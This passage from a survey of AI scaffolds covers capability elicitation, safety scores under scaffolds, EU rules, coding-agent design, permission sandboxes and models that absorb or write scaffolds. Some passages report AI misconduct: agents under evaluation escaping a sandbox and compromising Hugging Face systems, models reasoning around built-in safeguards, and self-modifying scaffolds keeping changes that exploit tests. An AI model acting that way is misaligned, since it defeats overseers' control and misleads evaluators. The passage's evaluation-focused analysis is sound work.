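But if a tenfold increase added 20 points, the same calculation would give only about 90. Davidson and colleagues call their figure very uncertain.

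The unit also misleads when extra training barely helps with a task, because a modest improvement then appears equivalent to an enormous amount of computation. One of the paper's calculations for mathematics gave a gain of 1.2 million. The unit is meaningless for tasks such as browsing the web, which no bare model can do, so the paper gave no figure for most scaffolds. Researchers also tend to publish the comparisons that make their methods look good. Later models showed smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting than the table suggests.

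An evaluator also can't multiply the gains together to predict the effect of combining improvements. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several improvements aimed at the same task yield diminishing returns, but they had too little data to test this. The figures show that cheap additions have sometimes matched large increases in training, but an evaluator can't use them to calculate how much to adjust a test for a new kind of danger.

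### Safety scores under different scaffolds

A scaffold can also change how a model behaves, and therefore its score on a safety benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the same 2,617 questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in total. The questions tested for social bias, belief in common falsehoods, *sycophancy* (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

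| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | −0.8 percentage points |
| Critic | A second call criticises the answer, and the model may revise it once | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | One call divides the question, others answer the parts, and a last call combines them | −7.3 points |

The drop under map-reduce amounts to one more unsafe answer in every 14. Gringras attributes much of it to the question format. Most items were multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the parts usually did not receive the answer options, just as Ought's judges had seen only one step of an argument. These calls answered an open question, and the last call had to turn their answers into a choice.

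Question format affects the results even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, removing the multiple-choice options raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 percentage points on the bias questions and by 19.6 on sycophancy. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones. These differences don't show that the model itself had become safer or more dangerous.

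The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often than when asked directly, while Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. A result for one model in one scaffold therefore does not reliably predict the result for another combination. Across the study, scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for benchmark choice.

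The small effect of ReAct is less reassuring than it looks, because the scaffold called the model again only after a tool request, and just 3,517 of 14,441 ReAct runs contained one. In the other three quarters or so, "ReAct" meant a single call with a longer prompt. The study also used short questions with no actions in the outside world, so it does not show how an agent with access to email or a bank account would behave. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, but the map-reduce result held when Gringras left that model out.

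### The EU Code and company frameworks

European rules now require developers to consider scaffolds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies to models rather than finished systems, but providers who follow it must also consider what other software people may build a model into, as far as they can foresee it.

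The most specific rules are in an appendix on elicitation. Providers who sign the Code must use state-of-the-art methods, such as scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation during the test. They must elicit at least as much capability as the people likely to misuse the model could. They must also "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". If a company plans to sell a model inside a coding agent, testing it only as a chatbot would break this rule. Providers must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities.

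Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a measure that ignores scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 falls below that threshold and GPT-4 above it, but GPT-3.5 in LATS did better at HumanEval than GPT-4 alone. A scaffold can give a smaller model some of the abilities the threshold is meant to catch. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

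Developers have their own frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the company's Preparedness Framework to Sol and two smaller models. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and has added safeguards accordingly. It found none of them "High" in AI self-improvement. Under-elicitation is a greater concern for the self-improvement finding, because if the tests missed an ability, the models could lack a safeguard they need.

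A framework outline on METR's website (2025), matched to the Code, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, predetermined points for repeating tests, and safety margins. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' disclosures with the Code's appendix. The measures it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts at some questions about weapons.

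### Allowing for scaffolds that do not exist yet

Evaluators cannot test a model with scaffolds that have not been invented yet. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged this limit for their own agents. Davidson and colleagues treat any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and recommend a *safety buffer*, under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

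Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and counted the whole test as passed at half the tasks. A simple calculation supports such a low bar. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 22 attempts with a probability of

```
1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90
```

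A scaffold that only repeats the task could therefore make an unreliable ability reliable. But this margin does not cover tasks the model always fails, and a missing tool can cause such failures, as it did for GPT-4-simple with web pages.

The Code requires a margin too, partly because of under-elicitation and "capability improvements after the time of assessment", but lets the provider choose its size. Davidson and colleagues' estimates offer little help in choosing one because they range from no gain to several thousandfold. METR's 2026 comparison suggests that heavily engineered scaffolds need not outperform a simple loop by much, at least on software tasks. But it covered two models and two products built for ordinary programming, so it provides little evidence about a scaffold designed for a particular attack.

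The margin matters less when tests are repeated, because it only has to last until the next one. Under the Code, providers must update their risk report when the risk changes materially because a model gains tools, can use more computation, or is built into new kinds of systems. For their most capable models, they must do so at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. Providers can respond to a new outside scaffold only if they know about it. The Code's suggested monitoring methods include watching software repositories and public forums.

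These remedies work best when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can then watch for dangerous uses, limit access and withdraw the model if a new scaffold makes it too capable. Once people have downloaded the weights, a later test can still reveal the danger, but the developer can't recall the copies. Nearly all the protection for such models has to come from the safety margin the developer sets before release.

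## Coding agents and the design of their tools, 2024 to 2026

Claude Code and Codex, the products METR compared with its own scaffolds, are coding agents, which let a model read, change and run software. Since 2024, engineers have learned much of what they know about scaffold design from working on such agents, because software suits an agent loop unusually well.

Programmers' tools already work in text, so source code, commands and error messages can go into a prompt unchanged. METR's early agents, by contrast, got stuck clicking buttons on web pages. Coding agents can also run a project's tests to see whether a change broke anything, and the error message often points to the faulty line. Auto-GPT usually had no such way to check its work. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) attributes much of a coding agent's ability to the testing and analysis tools it can call.

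Tests also made coding benchmarks possible. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task supplies the project's code and a real bug report or feature request from GitHub. A task counts as solved if the changed code passes tests written by people. Researchers often use SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks.

### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

The simplest way to let a model use a computer is to give it the Linux command line, or shell. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that models need an interface better suited to them. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse. *SWE-agent* calls the commands available to a model, together with the format of their results, an *agent-computer interface*.

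SWE-agent runs a ReAct loop with commands designed for a model:

- The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
- The editor replaces a range of lines in one command and then displays the result. A *linter*, a program that finds errors such as a missing bracket, checks each edit. If it finds a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit and asks the model to try again.
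- The search commands list up to 50 matches. If there are more, the scaffold lists none and asks for a narrower search.
- The scaffold keeps the five latest observations in full and reduces each older one to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems in the full SWE-bench benchmark. The same model solved 1.3% when a program retrieved the files most likely to be relevant and the model had to write a fix immediately. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent's interface at a time on SWE-bench Lite, where the complete interface solved 18.0%.

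| Change to the interface | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Editor without the linter | 15.0% |
| No editor, only shell commands | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of observations | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The model did worse with a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many code editors do, than with no search commands at all. It tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. Without the editor, it had to rewrite whole files or use awkward replacement commands that did not display the result. The linter helped because one bad edit was often followed by others. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after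 one failed edit.

The interface as a whole added seven percentage points over an agent with only the shell, which solved 11.0%. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt. Three points on this benchmark is nine tasks, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be luck. A better interface could not make up for poor understanding of the problem. About half of the failures were fixes that did not work or were too narrow.

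*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats such interfaces as a stopgap and proposes redesigning software itself so that machines can call it directly.

### Agentless and mini-SWE-agent

Two simpler designs challenged SWE-agent from different directions. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, removed the agent loop. Their program takes every bug through the same sequence:

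1. It gives the model a list of the project's files and asks which look suspicious. A search for passages similar in meaning to the bug report adds others. The model then narrows the choice using outlines of those files, and finally the code itself.
2. The model writes 40 candidate fixes, each consisting of a piece of text to find and its replacement.
3. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs these and the project's existing tests, discards the candidates that do worst, and submits the most common fix among the rest.

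With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. Xia and colleagues argued that models of the time were poor at choosing their own actions, and that one wrong step could cause errors in all the later ones. Runs of 30 or 40 turns were also hard to debug.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop, because Agentless chose among 40 fixes while SWE-agent submitted the result of one run. The model's tests were also a weak check. The chosen test reproduced the bug on 213 tasks, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests. In a fixed sequence, if the first step misses the faulty file, no later step sends the model back to look for it.

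mini-SWE-agent kept the loop and removed almost everything else. The team behind SWE-agent built it too, and asked what would happen if their agent were "100x simpler".

The agent in mini-swe-agent takes about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is the shell. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes commands in ordinary text instead of making structured tool calls. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it and returns the output.

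This design solved 65% of its GitHub issues in 2025, according to SWE-agent's *Nano SWE Agent*, and later 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, with Gemini 3 Pro. The scores from 2024 come from different subsets and much weaker models, so the rise is weak evidence about the scaffolds, but it does show that a strong model can manage without most of SWE-agent's interface. A model that rarely makes faulty edits gains little from an editor that rejects them. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent for a separate leaderboard, so that differences between scaffolds don't obscure differences between models.

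### What a coding agent puts in the prompt

A coding agent in 2026 sends the model a lot of text before the user's request. OpenAI's Codex, for example, sends general instructions written for the specific model, tool definitions, the permissions in force, instructions from the user's files, and the current folder (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

A tool definition gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. Codex's `shell` tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Users can add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Because definitions take up space in the model's context even when the model never uses the tool, Claude Code at first lists only the names of MCP tools and loads a full definition when the model needs it.

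Notes in files carry information from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, users write a project's conventions in `CLAUDE.md`, or in `AGENTS.md`, which other coding agents also read. Claude Code also saves its own notes, such as a user's preferences, and loads up to the first 200 lines at the start of each session.

A *skill* is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as publishing a change. Only a short description loads at the start, and the full text loads when the model or the user invokes the skill. Nine of the eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* support skills, and eight support MCP. The agents rely on file names and exact text searches to find code, and none of them searches by similarity of meaning, which Agentless used.

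### One bug fix in six calls

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for a session in which Claude Code fixes a bug that makes a website reject users just after it renews their login. Anthropic lists the steps but doesn't divide them into calls, so the division below is one plausible version.

| Call | What the model outputs | What the scaffold adds | Tokens in context afterwards |
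|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Instructions, notes, tool names and skill descriptions (7,850 tokens), then the user's request (45) | 7,895 |
| 1 | A request to read the main login file | The file, and the project's rules for that folder | 10,675 |
| 2 | Requests to read three related files, including the existing tests | The files, and the project's rules for tests | 15,465 |
| 3 | A search for `refreshToken` | The matching lines | 16,065 |
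| 4 | An explanation of the bug and an edit to fix it | A report from a program that tidies the code's layout | 17,385 |
| 5 | A new test for the bug and a request to run all the tests | Another layout report and the test results | 19,285 |
| 6 | A summary, with no tool request | Nothing, because the loop ends | 19,685 |

The model's explanation, edits and summary come to 2,200 tokens, about a ninth of the final context. The scaffold supplied most of the rest. Each of the six calls in the fix includes everything before it, so together they take in about 87,000 tokens, although the context never reaches 20,000.

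*Prompt caching* reduces the computation this repetition requires by letting the provider reuse earlier results when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one. When the user changes folder or permissions, Codex therefore adds a message at the end rather than editing an earlier one. Bolin recalls a bug that prevented reuse by listing MCP tools in an inconsistent order. SWE-agent would cause a similar problem because it shortens old observations, changing earlier text at almost every step.

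### Compaction

Longer jobs fill the context window, and the scaffold must then select what to drop. In early 2026, according to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), Claude Code compacted a conversation at about 80% of a 200,000-token window, and Codex at about 90% of a 272,000-token window. On newer models with larger windows, Claude Code's threshold varies by model and settings.

Pi, an open-source coding agent, uses a simple method to shorten its conversation history, described in its *Compaction Reference*. The scaffold keeps about the last 20,000 tokens word for word. A model summarises everything earlier, and the scaffold puts the summary before the recent messages. The next time, the model also receives the previous summary, so a mistake or an omission can carry over from one summary to the next, as in OpenAI's book summaries.

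Claude Code's summary of a conversation covers the user's requests, important pieces of code, errors and unfinished tasks. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code reloads after summarizing. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, it also rereads the most recently modified files, up to five. For any file over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the location.

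Compacting the short login session would save little. If the summary took 12% of the original space, as in Anthropic's simulation, the conversation would shrink from 11,835 tokens to about 1,400, but rereading the four files would add back about 6,900.

Codex once used a written summary as well. It now calls an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items. One item is encrypted and is meant to preserve what Bolin calls the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. This may keep more than a summary would, but users can't read the encrypted item to see what it leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* explains that in the institute's testing software, compaction changes only the model's input, and the agent keeps the full history.

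### Permissions and the stopping rule

The model can request any command, but the scaffold controls whether it runs. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before each file edit or shell command. In automatic mode, now the usual starting mode, a separate model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The main model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

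Codex relies partly on a *sandbox*, which restricts the folders that a command can change and the command's access to the network. The prompt describes these limits to the model, but the sandbox enforces them whatever the model does. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP tools need their own safeguards. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but these copies can't reverse a change to a remote database.

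Claude Code, Codex and Pi all stop when the model produces a response with no tool request. This rule is easy to program, but the agent can stop before the bug is fixed. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes optional limits on turns and spending, both off by default. Developers can also add a *hook*, code that runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop. The layout program in the login example is a hook, and another could run the tests whenever the agent is about to stop.

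### Minimal tools or a rich framework

Zechner (2025), who created Pi, argues for leaving most of this out in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. He had preferred Claude Code until it grew so much that, by his estimate, he had no use for 80% of what it did. Its prompt and tools changed with every release, which altered the model's behaviour and disrupted his work. He also objected to scaffolds that add text to the context without showing the user, because he believes controlling the context exactly leads to better code.

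Pi starts with four tools, which read, write and edit files and run shell commands. Its system prompt and tool definitions together take under 1,000 tokens, according to Real Python's *Pi*. In Anthropic's example, the system prompt alone takes 4,200. KDnuggets' *Working with Pi Coding Agents* lists MCP, permission prompts, to-do lists and subagents among the features Pi's core omits. Zechner also left out a step limit because he had never found a use for one.

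The argument for a richer scaffold rests mainly on benefits that a pass rate doesn't measure. *Harness Engineering* finds that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores come from different models and dates. The larger systems add safety controls, failure recovery, cost management and support for extensions. Separate tools also make permissions easier to enforce. Claude Code can let a file-reading tool run freely and in parallel with others, but a scaffold that offers only a shell has to check whether each command will read a file or delete one.

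Loading on demand has weakened the objection that extra features crowd the context. In Anthropic's example, the names of the MCP tools take 120 tokens and the skill descriptions take 450. Pi has gained four more built-in tools, which are off by default, and users can add much of what it omits as extensions. The two approaches now differ more in which features they turn on by default than in what they can do.

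Controlled experiments are needed to tell whether the extra parts also help a given model solve more tasks. For a researcher working in a disposable virtual machine, permission prompts mostly cause delay, and Pi's short prompt is easier to understand and keep constant. A company whose agent can reach customer records has a much stronger reason to accept a larger scaffold, provided that the scaffold enforces its limits in code and not just in the prompt.

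## Models that learn the scaffold's work or write the scaffold, 2024 to 2026

With a strong model, mini-SWE-agent can use just a shell and a loop to fix most of the bugs it is given. One explanation is that models have learned in training to do much of what scaffolds used to do. Strong models have also begun to write scaffolds, both for themselves and for weaker models.

### Training that replaces part of a scaffold

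In 2022, scaffolds added planning and checking from outside the model, through methods such as least-to-most prompting and self-consistency. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, can plan and check their steps within a single chain of thought.

Models learned to do the scaffold's work largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (for instance by running a project's tests), and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If the attempts include tool calls, the model also learns when to search, run code or abandon a plan. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes a shift from tool use that an outside program directs to "model-native" tool use, which the model directs itself.

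People who say that models "absorb" their scaffolds can mean two things. Training can make part of a scaffold unnecessary, as when a model reasons step by step without being told to. It can also make a model better at using a part that stays in place, as when Anthropic trained Claude on particular file-editing tools. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding agent's scaffold, according to *The best way to define a harness is as a "situated agent"* (2026). The second kind of training can make a model more dependent on its scaffold.

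*SkillScaffold* (2026) tested whether a model can learn to do the scaffold's work itself. Its training program lets the model attempt each task unaided, then adds written skills to the prompt, mainly for tasks on which every unaided attempt failed. The skills raised success on those tasks by 21.1 percentage points. Later in training, the model also did better without the skills on tasks where they had once helped, gaining 29.6 points on the household game ALFWorld and 16.6 points on τ²-Bench. But these tasks came from the training set, so ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement.

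*PATS* (2026) compared a model trained with skills in its prompt to one trained without them. With the skills removed from the prompt, the model trained with them assigned higher probability to successful ALFWorld solutions than the other model did. Restoring the skills raised its success rate further, to 34%, so it had absorbed only part of what they contained.

### Which parts should stay outside

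Dan McAteer, an engineer who works on agents, made the broadest version of the claim in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (August 2026). He compares what scaffolds require of models with what models can do. Auto-GPT required far more than GPT-4 could do. Code editors such as Cursor then returned control of the loop to the programmer. Claude Code gave control back to the model in February 2025, when models had become reliable enough to use it. Since then, in McAteer's account, developers have repeated a cycle: they train a model inside its scaffold, the model learns to do some of the scaffold's work, and they delete the parts of the scaffold it no longer needs.

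His examples include codex-1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it trained to keep working across several context windows through compaction. He reports that Anthropic recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. The deletion fits his account well, but compaction is a weaker example, because a model can learn to work well with it while software outside the model still stores and replaces the conversation.

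Harrison Chase, a co-founder of the agent-software company LangChain, rejects the claim that models will absorb the scaffolding. *most of the agent is the harness* quotes him as accepting only one part of it, that much of the scaffolding needed in 2023 is no longer needed.

McAteer makes an exception for permissions, identity and trust: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." He expects the scaffold to remain as an interface that controls when an agent may interrupt a person and which decisions need approval.

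Engineers who build controls for agents agree that the controls belong outside the model. In *Agent harness engineering*, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue that capabilities can move into the model but that permissions, sandboxes and policies need to be enforced separately. They cite an incident in July in which agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* adds that a model can reason its way around safeguards built into it, and recommends limits enforced by the operating system. Red Hat sells software for this purpose, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

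A trained habit makes an action unlikely, whereas a working sandbox blocks it whatever the model outputs. Suppose a model declines a forbidden action 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 independent opportunities, the chance that it takes the action at least once is

```
1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63
```

Outside controls can fail too, as the July incident showed, and they can make an agent less useful. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft faced this problem with an agent that maintains cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, and permanent login credentials gave it more autonomy but made it less safe. Microsoft chose to move control into the software that runs the agent.

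### Students trained on a scaffold's traces

Iterated amplification also depends on a model learning to do in one run what a scaffold does in many. To test this, Gai and colleagues put a model in a scaffold, which they call the teacher, and recorded its *traces*, the full sequence of calls and answers. They then trained a student model of the same size on the traces and tested it without the scaffold.

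One task was to write strings of 64 brackets, using four kinds of bracket and closing each in the right order. For example, `([])` is valid and `([)]` is not. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a grid of 25 squares. The models were tiny, with about 680,000 parameters.

The first scaffold, which the researchers used on both tasks, could undo steps. A checker estimated the model's chance of finishing correctly before and after each new step, and the scaffold undid the step with a probability of roughly

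```
1 − (chance after the step) / (chance before the step)
```

If a move cut the chance from 80% to 20%, the scaffold undid it 75% of the time. The second scaffold, used only on Sokoban, was a search program called A\*. It kept a list of positions and explored the most promising one first. It considered only the two moves the model rated most likely. This teacher solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of puzzles in a set whose solutions were mostly longer.

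Students trained only on traces did worse than the original model alone. Students that started from the original model and trained on a mixture of traces and ordinary solutions did about as well as the original model, but far worse than the teacher. Using 20 times as many traces barely helped.

Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the teacher that could undo steps. They never matched A\*, although the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13.

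The researchers also tried a simpler scaffold on the bracket task. Whenever a checker found a mistake, it deleted the last four brackets and let the model continue. The students learned to request these deletions themselves.

| System | Valid strings, usual mix of brackets | Valid strings, reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Model in the scaffold, with a perfect checker | 99.6% | 87.3% |
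| Same-size students | 95.7% to 97.0% | 54.3% to 68.0% |

Gai and colleagues report that these students matched the teacher's accuracy on the usual mix, where the teacher had little advantage over the original model. On the reversed mix, the best student scored only three points above the original model.

The students also worked without the checker. In Sokoban, one version of the checker ran its own search to test whether the puzzle was still solvable, which gave the teacher information the student lacked. Some of the gap may therefore come from losing the checker rather than from the student's size.

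An experiment on competition mathematics avoids that problem because its scaffold had no checker. Gai and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with its long reasoning mode turned off. The scaffold arranged calls in a tree. Calls at the bottom attempted the problem independently, and each call above them wrote a new solution based on several attempts from the level below. With four branches at each point and three levels of branching, the number of calls is

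```
1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85
```

The model alone solved about 31% of the 500 test problems, and the 85-call scaffold solved 43.6%. The students, which had to write out a whole tree of attempts in one run, levelled off near 36%, a gain about two fifths as large as the scaffold's. Training more of the model's weights made little difference. A 4B student used in place of the 1.7B one outscored the scaffolded teacher, but a 4B model is probably better at mathematics to begin with, so the result doesn't show how much of its success came from absorbing the scaffold.

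Long traces also make it hard to train a student model to do the scaffold's work. QED-Nano, a 4B model trained to write mathematical proofs, did not clearly improve with trees of five to seven calls. It improved with a tree of 40 calls, but the trace was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the context window available for training a student.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) got a better result with a different method, training a 9B model to reproduce the behaviour that specialised scaffolds had produced on spreadsheets, app use and chemistry, then running it in a plain scaffold. The model's average score rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% it scored with the specialised scaffolds before training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this method *harness distillation*. The result is consistent with that of Gai and colleagues because the trained model still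 had a plain scaffold, which let it take many steps on tasks such as operating several apps instead of fitting all the work into one run.

The training method may also matter. Gai and colleagues trained their students only by imitation. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that having an expert correct a weaker model's own attempts can help where imitation fails.

### A theorem about path-finding

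Better training might have closed some of these gaps, so Gai and colleagues also looked for a limit that no training could remove. They used their path-finding example, in which each model call looks up one entry in a table of one-way links and the scaffold determines whether any route leads from *s* to *t*. It combines the answers by *breadth-first search*, which finds every point one link away from *s*, then every point two links away, and so on:

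```
reached = {s}
frontier = {s}
while frontier is not empty:
    new = every v outside reached that some u in frontier links to   # one call per pair (u, v)
    add new to reached
    frontier = new
answer "yes" if t is in reached, otherwise "no"
```

In an example with five points and the links 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 5→4, the question is whether a route leads from 1 to 4. The scaffold makes four calls from point 1 and finds 2, three calls from 2 and finds 3, two calls from 3 and finds 4, and one call from 4 that finds nothing. After these ten calls, it answers yes. With *N* points, it never needs more than *N*² calls.

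A student without the scaffold has to answer from the table directly. The theorem compares two classes of yes-or-no problems:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, but the number of layers may not grow at all. Each gate performs a basic logical operation or tests whether enough of its inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers immediately.
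- NL contains the problems that a machine can solve by guessing, with a working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The correct answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes. Path-finding belongs to NL because the machine needs to remember only its current point and the number of steps taken. For a million points, that takes about 20 bits each.

Path-finding is also among the hardest problems in NL. Any other NL problem can be translated into it by treating each possible state of the guessing machine as a point and each legal step as a link. The machine can reach "yes" exactly when a route leads there from its starting state. A TC⁰ circuit can do this translation, so a TC⁰ circuit that solved every path-finding problem could be extended to solve every problem in NL. NL would then lie inside TC⁰, which Gai and colleagues say most researchers believe is false.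 Assuming it is false, they prove that no student of this kind can answer every path-finding question correctly.

A short chain of thought doesn't help. Suppose its length grows only as the logarithm of the input's length *n*. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and *c* is a constant, the number of possible chains is about

```
V^(c × log₂(n + 1)) = (n + 1)^(c × log₂ V)
```

The right-hand side is a fixed power of *n* + 1. For example, with a two-token vocabulary, *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,023, the chain has ten tokens and 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check all of them in parallel with only two extra layers, so the student remains within TC⁰.

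A model can escape the limit by writing a much longer chain of thought, which lets it carry out the search one step at a time. Current reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, far more than the theorem allows. A model can also escape the limit if its number of layers grows with the size of the problem. The theorem concerns what happens as the network being searched grows without limit. For a network of any fixed size, a large enough model can answer correctly, so the theorem doesn't prove that the students in the Sokoban and mathematics experiments had to fail.

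Gai and colleagues tested how longer reasoning affects accuracy on 20-step arithmetic problems. They trained a small model to write only the first few steps before answering. Without a scaffold, its accuracy jumped when it learned to write 19 of the 20 steps, and matched that of the scaffolded version. But the scaffold had an unusual advantage because its checker compared each step with the correct solution.

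### Scaffolds that models design

A scaffold consists mostly of text and code, so a model that can program can write one. Hu, Lu and Clune treated scaffold design as a search problem in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024). One model, the meta-agent, writes a new agent as a program. The system tests the agent and saves its code and score in an archive, which the meta-agent reads before writing the next agent.

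In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and archives those that work, including mediocre ones, because one of them may lead to a better design later. The pass rate on a set of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version relies on test scores instead, so it can improve without proofs but can also keep changes that merely exploit the tests.

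Automatic redesign can also help with professional work. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) used a program to repeatedly rewrite the scaffold around an open model attempting legal tasks. On test tasks the program had not seen, the model met 80.1% of individual requirements, up from 63.4%, but it met every requirement on only 5% of tasks, up from zero.

### Strong models writing scaffolds for weak ones

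In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The test questions were about what characters in stories know, believe and want. Each strong model received 195 solved examples, 5% of the total, and could revise its scaffold any number of times before submitting it. The researchers then scored the scaffold on all 3,900 questions.

All 57 scaffolds improved on the model's unaided score, by a mean of 27.5 percentage points. The best scored 91.2%.

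| Who wrote the scaffold | Mean accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Human researchers | 93.9% |

The builder's ability and effort mattered far more than the coding product it worked in. Moving builders from Cursor to their own vendor's product raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average. How often builders tested a scaffold on the solved examples also made almost no difference.

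Much of the gain came from answering questions with ordinary code instead of the weak model. Where Qian and colleagues could tell how each answer was produced, scaffolds that answered more questions in code tended to score higher. One scaffold written by Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% without using GPT-5.4-mini for any answers. Code answered about 94% of questions on BigToM, a benchmark generated from templates, usually by checking whether a character had seen something change. It answered only about 36% on the benchmark with the most free-form dialogue.

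Simple fixes could also have raised the low starting score. Two of the four benchmarks offered two choices per question, and the unaided model scored 50.3% on one and 41.2% on the other, no better than guessing. Some of its errors may therefore have come from misreading questions or formatting answers badly. Every scaffold enforced the answer format, and many corrected for questions that asked for the least likely option instead of the most likely one.

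These scaffolds show that a strong model can turn its understanding of a task into a reusable program that takes little compute to run. Such a program is useful to someone with many similar questions, but the scaffolds are weaker evidence that the program helps a small model reason. When Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger model, replaced GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all the benefit came from BigToM, and scaffolds lowered the score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark.

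### More reliable or more capable

A scaffold can raise a model's pass rate by making it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, or by enabling it to solve new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. To distinguish the two effects, they ran each system many times on every task and measured *pass@k*, the share of tasks a system solves at least once in *k* attempts (pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate).

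Suppose one scaffold always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. If another scaffold solves each task 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 99.9%.

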